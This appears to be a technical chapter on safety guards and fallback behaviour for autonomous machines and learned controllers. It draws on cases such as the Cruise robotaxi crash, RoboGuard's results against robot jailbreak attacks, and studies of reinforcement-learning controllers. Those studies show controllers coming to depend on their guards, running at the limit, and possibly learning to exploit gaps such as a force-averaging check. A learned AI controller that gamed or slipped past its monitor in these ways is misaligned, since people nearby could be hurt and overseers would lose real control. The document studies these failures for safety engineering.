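Unlike the Tempe car, which braked too little, a driverless car in San Francisco did harm by carrying out its fallback, which was to pull over. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then began to pull over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, and she suffered severe injuries.

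Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024) studies the crash using Exponent's report, which Cruise published in redacted form, and another by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided. It then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so the software directed it to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop.

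Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors by the car that Exponent identified in its report. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, since a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. But the guard then has two possible safe states and has to perceive the situation correctly to choose between them. A simpler rule would keep the car still after any contact that might involve a person until somebody has checked. This would sometimes block traffic after a car hit a plastic cone, and it would need an exception for places such as railway crossings. The rule would have prevented the dragging if the car had recognised that the contact might involve a person.

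California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says the regulator did so partly because the company failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman.

Waymo said in December 2025 that a separate onboard layer in its robotaxis validates the paths that the learned planner generates. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a collision-avoidance system that runs alongside its main software and can brake the car. How much these checks add depends partly on whether they have their own perception. The Cruise car had not correctly located the woman, so a check that used the same information might have found nothing blocking the pullover.

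### When there is no safe state

A car can usually stop somewhere acceptable, but an aircraft in flight can't, and the holding circle that Hobbs and colleagues suggest is safe only while the fuel lasts. A drone flying at 20 metres per second, 10 kilometres from its landing site, needs more than eight minutes of battery life to get there. Its guard therefore has to include energy in the safe set and command a return while the drone still has a reserve. A guard that acted only when the battery was low could put the drone in a circle that it can't leave safely.

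A power grid can't be stopped safely the way a car can be parked. Generation has to match demand from one second to the next, and switching everything off would cause the blackout that operators want to prevent. A guard can stop a learned controller from acting, but the grid's condition keeps changing. In the competition that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, doing nothing failed in most scenarios. The nearest thing to a fallback is automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers.

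#### Robots that fall when the power is cut

The problem is clearest in walking robots, because safe torque off removes the torque that keeps a two-legged robot standing. If a 60-kilogram robot collapses and its centre of mass drops 70 centimetres, the fall releases about 410 joules and could take less than 0.4 seconds. In the earlier example of an arm hitting somebody's chest, the contact limits permitted about 1.6 joules. Only part of the fall's energy would reach a person under the robot, but even a hundredth of it, about 4 joules, would exceed that limit.

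A better fallback is for the robot to crouch or sit down before the power goes off. This might take two seconds, and the battery, motors, joint sensors, balance sensor and balance software all become part of the safety function because they have to keep working during that time. An ordinary emergency stop needs only a reliable way to cut the power. If the balance software is a neural network, as in many recent humanoids, the fallback is learned as well. The designers then need either a conventional controller that can bring the robot down from any posture in which the network might fail, or a way to keep people far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them.

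An ISO working group has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Robot makers including Agility and Boston Dynamics have taken part. The draft was still at an early stage in 2025. Until ISO publishes the standard, manufacturers have to justify their own choice of what a walking robot should do in an emergency, using standards written mostly for machines that stay in place when they lose power.

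Whether stopping is safe also depends on what the robot is carrying. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that has to stop while holding a mug. Putting the mug down is a good fallback only if a suitable surface is within reach and the path to it is clear. Even then, the robot has to check that the load is stable and the area is free before it continues the task.

### Harms that no force limit describes

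Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put a pan of hot soup on a low table next to a toddler. The robot can do this without touching anybody or exceeding any limit on torque, speed or contact force, but the child can still pull the pan over.

An engineer who had thought of this case could write a deterministic rule for it. For example, the rule might prevent the robot from leaving anything hotter than 50 degrees Celsius within 1.2 metres of the floor when a child is at home. The robot could check most of these conditions with a thermometer and a height measurement, but it would also need a way to detect whether a child is at home. Other hazards, such as bleach and another cleaning product, or a chair under an open window, would each need a separate rule and often a different method of detection.

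*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a common arrangement in which the model sets goals and constraints while a faster conventional controller moves the machine. It treats a model's false output as a disturbance of limited size. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, a limited error in the settings causes a limited error in the command. This can help show that a robot will remain stable, although the survey finds that proofs of stability are mostly missing. The size of an error doesn't measure harm to a child, because moving a pan 40 centimetres from the back of a counter to its edge is a small error in the robot's coordinates but could put the pan within the child's reach.

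#### Checking plans against written rules

RoboGuard, a system published in 2025, checks a language model's plan before a robot carries it out. *Physical AI* describes two stages. A separate language model, which never receives the user's messages, first uses general safety rules and a description of the surroundings to write constraints. For example, if the rule is "do not harm anyone" and a person is standing in an area, the model forbids entering that area. Conventional software then checks the plan against the constraints and resolves conflicts while preserving as much of the user's request as it can.

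In tests with attacks designed to make robots do harmful things, RoboGuard reduced the attackers' success rate from 92.3% to 2.3% without hurting performance on safe tasks. Attackers who adapted to the guard succeeded in 2.5% to 5.2% of attempts. However, an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, thirty attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

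The second stage can work correctly and still approve a dangerous plan. If the description of the room omits the toddler, or nobody supplied a rule about hot objects, the software has no constraint to enforce. ASIMOV, another project in the survey, tests whether models recognise undesirable situations as people do. That addresses the gap in the rules, but the situations are described to the model, so ASIMOV doesn't test whether a robot detects them in a real kitchen.

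#### Working out the rules from what the robot sees

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system meant to close both gaps. A model that handles images and text identifies unsafe areas from the robot's camera images, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign or the space between traffic cones. A second network finds those objects in the image, and the system uses depth measurements to place them on a map. A barrier-function guard then keeps the robot out of the unsafe areas.

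Four guards were compared in simulated warehouses, hospitals and residential streets. Half of the 60 trials sent the robot somewhere it shouldn't go, and the other half gave it an acceptable task.

| Guard | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids physical obstacles only | 100% | 0% |
| Uses rules that a language model wrote in advance | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
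| CORE with correct rules from a person | 100% | 96.6% |

On a real four-legged Spot robot, CORE handled 26 of 30 trials correctly. In one of the four failures, the model blocked a safe route. The other three came from objects the system didn't recognise or areas it put in the wrong place on the map. The barrier function, which is the deterministic part, caused none of the failures in simulation or on the robot. It always kept the robot out of unsafe areas that the system had mapped correctly.

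CORE is also slow. The chosen model takes 4.1 seconds to analyse an image, so a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels about 4 metres between results. In the simulated failures caused by wrong rules, the model detected the danger too late. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but was right on only 75% of the test images, compared with 88% for the chosen model.

Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe, if their estimate of how often the model detects unsafe areas is correct. They don't assume that a second look is independent of the first, because an area that is hard to recognise once will probably be hard to recognise again. They allot a third of the permitted 10% risk to surroundings where the model may never recognise the danger. The result is useful for a laboratory robot that would otherwise ignore warning signs. By comparison, a 90% chance of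 working when needed is the minimum for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

Whether the robot can stop safely also depends on when the rule check happens. If CORE or RoboGuard rejects the instruction before the robot picks up the soup, the robot can refuse. But if the toddler walks in halfway through the task, the robot is already holding a hot pan, and the guard has to choose a safe place to put it down.

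## What learned controllers do under a guard

Calculations for a guarded controller usually assume that it issues dangerous commands at a fixed rate. This assumption suits a conventional program, which does not change when engineers add a guard. Engineers train many learned controllers with *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries commands, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts the controller to increase that reward. A guard that is active during training changes those results and therefore what the controller learns. The controller may learn to keep well inside the limits, but it may also learn to rely on the guard for safety, to run constantly at the limit, or to exploit situations that the guard misjudges.

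Engineers still have good reason to train with a guard, because a robot arm learning by trial and error can injure somebody or break itself.

### 880 controllers, with and without a guard

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers to find out how a guard affects learning. They had first tried to replicate earlier studies of safe training, but almost all the reported improvements disappeared once they removed inconsistencies in the comparisons, such as easier starting positions for the safe method. In their own experiment, they therefore varied one element at a time and repeated every combination with ten random seeds, which determine the chance events in training.

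The controllers learned three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and docking one spacecraft with another in two and in three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres away and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The guard enforces a speed limit that gets lower as the craft approaches:

highest permitted speed = 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance

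This gives 0.46 metres per second at 125 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. The second figure is above the docking speed, so the controller has to do the final braking itself.

Hamilton and colleagues tested four guards on the docking tasks. Two switch to a backup controller and two correct the command as little as possible. One guard of each type uses a stored formula for the safe set, and the other simulates what the backup would do. There were five training set-ups:

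- no guard
- no guard, but a penalty for breaking a limit
- a guard, without any penalty when it intervenes
- a guard, with a small penalty for each intervention
- a guard whose corrected command replaces the controller's own command in the training data

They also compared PPO, an algorithm that learns only from commands the current controller chose, with SAC, which can learn from other commands too. After training, each controller made 100 test runs with the guard on and 100 with it off. Each figure below averages 1,000 runs. The table gives the share of successful dockings in two dimensions for controllers trained with PPO.

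| Guard during training | No penalty, guard on → off | With penalty, guard on → off |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, formula | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% |
| Switching, simulation | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% |
| Correcting, formula | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% |
| Correcting, simulation | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% |

Without a penalty for interventions, three of the four guards produced controllers that docked reliably with the guard and usually failed without it. The guard that used a formula to correct commands changed the command in 88% of steps. A penalty of only 0.001 per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, reduced the drop in success when that guard was removed from over 70 percentage points to 14.

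A controller can depend on a guard for safety even if it completes its task about as often without one. The success rates in the first row don't show this dependence. With the guard off, the controllers trained without a penalty docked about as often as with it on, but they broke a speed limit in 155 of their 230 steps on average. Those trained with a penalty broke one in about 1 step out of 700.

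In three dimensions, the penalty removed nearly all of the controllers' dependence on the guard for three of the four guards. These controllers succeeded in 89% to 94% of runs, and turning the guard off changed that rate by no more than 3 percentage points. The fourth guard intervened at almost every step. Controllers from three training set-ups got identical average scores under it, so the guard must have been steering the craft by itself. Controllers trained without this guard docked in 80% of runs on their own but in only 3% under it.

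The pendulum was much easier. PPO controllers from every set-up except the one with corrected commands kept it upright without needing the guard. SAC rarely learned to dock, partly because the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind, so its docking results provide little evidence about dependence on the guard.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a guard always risks dependence, but that chance affects whether a particular controller develops it. In their data, four groups of ten controllers trained with a penalty and no guard had success rates ranging from 68% to 93% when they ran without a guard. Differences of that size between kinds of guard may therefore be due to chance. The drop from 96% to 23% is much larger, and it was measured on the same controllers.

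They advise training without a guard and penalising violations when this is safe, which in practice means in simulation. If training itself must be safe, they recommend a guard with a penalty, preferably the switching guard with a formula.

### Why the controller learns so little from being corrected

A controller can come to depend on its guard partly because the learning algorithm credits the wrong command. If a controller orders full acceleration towards an obstacle and the guard brakes instead, the car stops safely, and the algorithm records that ordering full acceleration led to a good result. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a guard which overwrites commands can disrupt the link between a command and its reward in this way. The set-up with a guard and no penalty stores such misleading records, and the controller did become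 dependent, although the experiment can't separate this cause from others.

One remedy is to credit the command that the machine carried out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for the critic, the part of the learning software that predicts future rewards. But when Hamilton and colleagues replaced the controller's command with the executed one throughout the training data, PPO controllers docked in at most 3% of runs, even with the guard on. They blame a lack of exploration near the limits. A more basic problem is that PPO's calculations assume the controller chose the commands in its data. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) therefore state in *Safety Filtering While Training* that algorithms of this type must store the controller's own proposal, while algorithms like SAC can store either the proposal or the executed command. SAC learned the pendulum task from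 corrected commands and never dropped the pendulum in tests without the guard, but that task was easy for nearly every set-up.

Könighofer and colleagues describe another remedy, in which the controller is given a list of safe commands to choose from, so the guard does not have to replace any. This is simple when there are only a few separate commands, such as opening or closing a valve, and the learning algorithm accepts such a list.

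A second cause of dependence is that a guard can turn many different commands into the same one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Take the car from the barrier-function example, travelling at 10 metres per second with an obstacle 15 metres ahead. The guard requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder, so it changes all three of these commands to −2.5:

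| Controller's command | Command after correction | Impact speed without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| −2 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | 6.3 m/s |
| 0 | −2.5 m/s² | 10 m/s |
| +5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | 15.8 m/s |

All three produce the same motion and the same reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that −2 was nearly right. The impact speeds are for a car that keeps following the original command.

Aliasing follows from the geometry of the correction, so showing that it happens doesn't require an experiment. It is less clear how much aliasing makes a controller depend on its guard. Switching guards alias commands more crudely, because they replace every rejected command with the backup's command.

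A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the information the controller needs to learn which way to change its commands. At one point per metre per second squared of correction, the penalties for the commands in the table would be 0.5, 2.5 and 7.5 points.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) is more optimistic and predicts that a controller will learn over time to avoid commands the guard would block. The controllers that still needed correction in 88% of steps after training are evidence against this, at least when there is no penalty. The survey also notes that a guarded controller never experiences some states. It suggests lifting the guard gradually as the controller becomes safer, but gives no measurement of how well this works.

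### Running at the limit

In the docking experiment, it's possible to calculate how close the controllers came to the speed limit. A craft that kept exactly to the limit from 125 metres to 20 metres would need

(1 ÷ 0.00205) × ln(0.457 ÷ 0.241) ≈ 311 seconds

Controllers trained with the formula-based correcting guard and no penalty took 327 seconds on average to dock, so they must have been close to the limit for nearly the whole approach. With the guard off, their runs lasted 137 seconds and mostly failed. Controllers trained with the switching guard and a penalty learned to be safe by themselves, but they took about 700 seconds to dock, more than twice as long.

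A controller can run at the limit without malfunctioning. These controllers were rewarded for getting closer, and the algorithm weighted early rewards slightly more than late ones, so the fastest permitted approach was close to the best one. An engineer might want this behavior from a machine whose limits are right. But it means that any error in the limit, the model or the sensor matters all the time, whereas such an error would rarely affect a controller that stays well inside the limits.

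A guard can also cause *chattering*, in which the controller repeatedly tries to cross the limit and the guard repeatedly stops it, making the machine move jerkily. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied this with a Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, flying a figure of eight. In simulation, they made the permitted space 5% smaller than the path, so any controller that followed the path well would press against the limits.

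Researchers changed a drone controller's training in three ways. The guard corrected commands during training, the controller lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction's size, and every practice flight began in a state from which the guard could keep the drone safe. They tested all the controllers with the guard on. The new training raised the score by up to 7.3% and reduced abrupt changes in the commands by up to 75%, compared with training that used neither the guard nor the penalty.

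Training with a penalty for breaking limits, but no guard, achieved much of this. Training with the guard raised the score only 2.0% above that of the best penalty-trained controller, and made commands at most 7.8% smoother than those of the smoothest one. The guard's clearer advantage was safety during training, when 0.22% of steps broke a limit, compared with 67% or more for controllers trained without it. The few remaining violations occurred because the guard was allowed to exceed its limits slightly when it could find no other solution.

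Guarded training was about five times slower per step in the simulation, but it reached a good score in fewer steps. Larger penalties made the commands smoother, but a medium penalty gave the highest score.

In the hardware test, each controller trained in simulation and then flew a real Crazyflie five times. Training with the guard improved the score by up to 20% over training with neither guard nor penalty, but by at most 1.5% over training with a penalty alone. Abrupt command changes were up to 35% lower than with neither and 7% higher than with the penalty alone.

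When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the guard in simulation, every controller broke the limits. Larger training penalties reduced the violations but did not eliminate them, probably because the path led outside the permitted space. They advise leaving the guard on permanently, even after such training.

### A proof that a guard need not cost performance

Guards don't have to hold learned controllers back, although results like these have given them that reputation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect guard, which never lets the machine leave the largest possible safe set and never changes a command that would have kept it there.

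In outline, the argument treats the guard as part of the machine, so learning becomes an ordinary problem in which every command is safe. Any learned controller combined with the guard behaves like some safe controller on the original machine, so the pair can't outperform the best safe controller. The guard leaves the best safe controller's commands unchanged, so that controller performs equally well with the guard. The best possible score under the guard therefore equals the best safe score on the original machine. If training gets within a small amount ε of that score under the guard, the learned controller and guard together are also within ε of the best safe score on the original machine.

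The proof requires that:

- every training run starts inside the safe set
- the machine, the rewards and the guard don't change over time, and rewards have an upper and lower bound
- a perfect guard exists
- the same guard stays on after training

It also doesn't guarantee that training will get close to the best score. An algorithm that would converge without the guard will converge with it, but Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

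Engineers can easily arrange safe starts and bounded rewards, but a perfect guard is much harder to build. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact calculation of the largest safe set becomes impractical for machines described by more than six continuous quantities, so engineers settle for smaller or approximate safe sets. Barrier-function guards break the second condition on purpose. The car's guard, for example, forbids acceleration at 20 metres from the obstacle, although the car could speed up briefly and still stop in time. A switching guard that intervenes only at the last safe moment comes closer to the theorem's ideal, which may partly explain why Hamilton and colleagues got their best results from one.

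A real machine's behavior also changes as brakes wear and roads get wet. Könighofer and colleagues describe guards that change by design, relaxing their thresholds as the controller improves, but they say that the usual guarantee of convergence applies only if the guard's corrections stay fixed. The proof of convergence also assumes that the guard acts on the machine's true state, which a guard that uses a camera and a neural network may not have.

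Oh and colleagues tested their idea on a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities, far too many for an exact calculation, so they used neural networks to approximate the safe set and the backup controller. One guard relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe and allowed some violations. A second guard simulated whether the backup could stop the car and allowed none. Training with either guard produced final scores at least as high as training without one.

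#### What happens when the safe set is too small

A real guard can be far from a perfect one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) used a simple backup controller and a model that the system learned as it ran. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The guard intervened at every step, so the learned controller never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, which earned full marks for safety and 1,000 points for staying up.

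In another test, a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed. The guarded controller was safe in every final test but scored 31 points. A method that only penalised violations scored 171 and had an 81% probability of staying safe. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the limits of their method to the quality of the backup and the size of the safe set that engineers can verify.

#### Good performance and dependence together

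The theorem is consistent with the finding that guards can create dependence. A controller that commands full acceleration whenever the guard will block it can still be optimal under the theorem, because optimality there depends only on the commands that reach the machine. Goodall and Belardinelli found that, at the end of training, their learned controllers were still unsafe without the guard, even though the guarded system was safe.

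Which result matters more depends on how likely the guard is to fail. The controller's dependence on the guard does no harm if the guard is perfect, but if the guard may have a fault, that dependence increases the controller's own rate of dangerous failures, one of the two factors in Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a controller and its monitor. An engineer can't assume that a rate measured for a controller trained without the guard also holds for one trained under it.

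### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A guard that judges each command separately can permit a series of small risks that together exceed what its designers would accept. In a thought experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a controller makes four decisions, each time choosing between a safe command and a risky one with a 10% chance of leading to an accident. The designers accept a total risk of 10%, so the controller may choose the risky command only once.

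At each decision, a guard might check whether the total risk would stay acceptable if the controller took one risk now and behaved safely afterwards. If the guard ignores risks the controller has already taken, this check always passes. A controller that gets more reward from the risky command will then keep choosing it, and four such commands with a 10% risk each give a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. To prevent this, the guard has to include past risks in the total.

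So far this is an argument about learned controllers, without an observed case. MCAS, a conventional system on the 737 MAX, has caused harm in a similar way because it could repeat a movement that was within its limit each time.

One remedy is a risk budget. Goodall and Belardinelli's guard accepts a command only if the chance of failing to recover afterwards is below a small threshold, which it chooses to keep the total risk over all steps within the budget. For the hopping robot, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps gives a total risk of at most 10%. None of their guarded controllers broke a safety limit in the final tests in ten simulated environments, although some did early in training, before the model was accurate. The guarantee also depends on that model. They didn't test the guard without the budget, so the results don't show how much the budget contributed.

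### Gaps between the guard's model and the machine

Most worryingly, a controller may learn to exploit a mistake in the guard. For example, a guard might limit a robot's average pushing force over a tenth of a second to 140 newtons. If the robot pushes with 500 newtons for 0.02 seconds and 50 newtons for the next 0.08, the average is 140, so the guard permits it. A controller that gave commands at random would rarely produce this pattern, but one rewarded for forcing a tight peg into a hole might find it and then use it every time.

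If a gap in the guard covers one in 10,000 possible commands, random tests will hit it about once in 10,000 commands. That rate doesn't predict how often a controller will use the gap once training rewards it for doing so. Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulations showed that more training can change which dangers reach the guard, but not that the network was exploiting the guard's mistakes.

There is little evidence from hardware. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used real four-rotor drones to imitate spacecraft, with a barrier-function guard. In one test, a conventional controller deliberately steered towards a collision, and the guard was meant to keep the centres of the two craft at least 10 metres apart on the simulated scale. This was the combined radius of the simulated craft, so the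 limit left no margin. When the guard received only the simulated position, the simulated craft stayed in the safe area but the real drone strayed outside it. When the guard received the drone's measured position instead, both the simulated and measured positions entered the unsafe area. The guard still held the craft close to the 10-metre limit, whereas the controller alone would have driven it to the other craft's centre.

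The controller in that test was conventional and only pushed in one direction, so the test shows a gap but not a learned controller exploiting it. A learned controller rewarded for getting close could push just as persistently. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a guard that allows for disturbances, but they didn't test one.

The researchers also flew a neural network that had trained without the guard. The guard intervened often to enforce speed limits, and the network missed some of the points it was supposed to inspect. When the network and the guard received the drone's measured positions, the drone drifted towards the laboratory wall, and a second guard had to intervene. This guard used a model of the drone instead of a spacecraft, so it could protect against a danger that the first one didn't cover.

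In the Crazyflie flights, the guard's guarantee assumed a bound on the error in its model of the drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.127 but set the bound at 0.052 because many of the largest errors were outliers, so the guarantee didn't cover the worst errors they had measured. They don't report that any controller learned to produce such errors, which would have been difficult because the controllers trained only in simulation.

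Simulations haven't provided a clear case of a controller learning to exploit a guard either. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, violations got past the guard that relied on a network's estimate, but a total count can't separate chance errors from errors the controller had learned to cause. The closest example is Krame Kadurha and colleagues' grid controller, which used a flaw in the simulator to cancel simulated attacks. However, people had found that flaw and written the rule that used it, and the flaw wasn't in a guard.

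The absence of documented cases is only weak reassurance. In the docking study, the guard used the same equations of motion as the simulator, so there was hardly any mismatch for a controller to exploit. An experiment to detect exploitation would train controllers against a guard with a known error and measure how often they exploited the error as their scores improved. Until such results exist, it would be sensible to measure the important limits with a second sensor that neither the guard nor the reward uses. In the peg example, a fast force sensor at the gripper would record the 500-newton pushes that don't show up in the guard's average.
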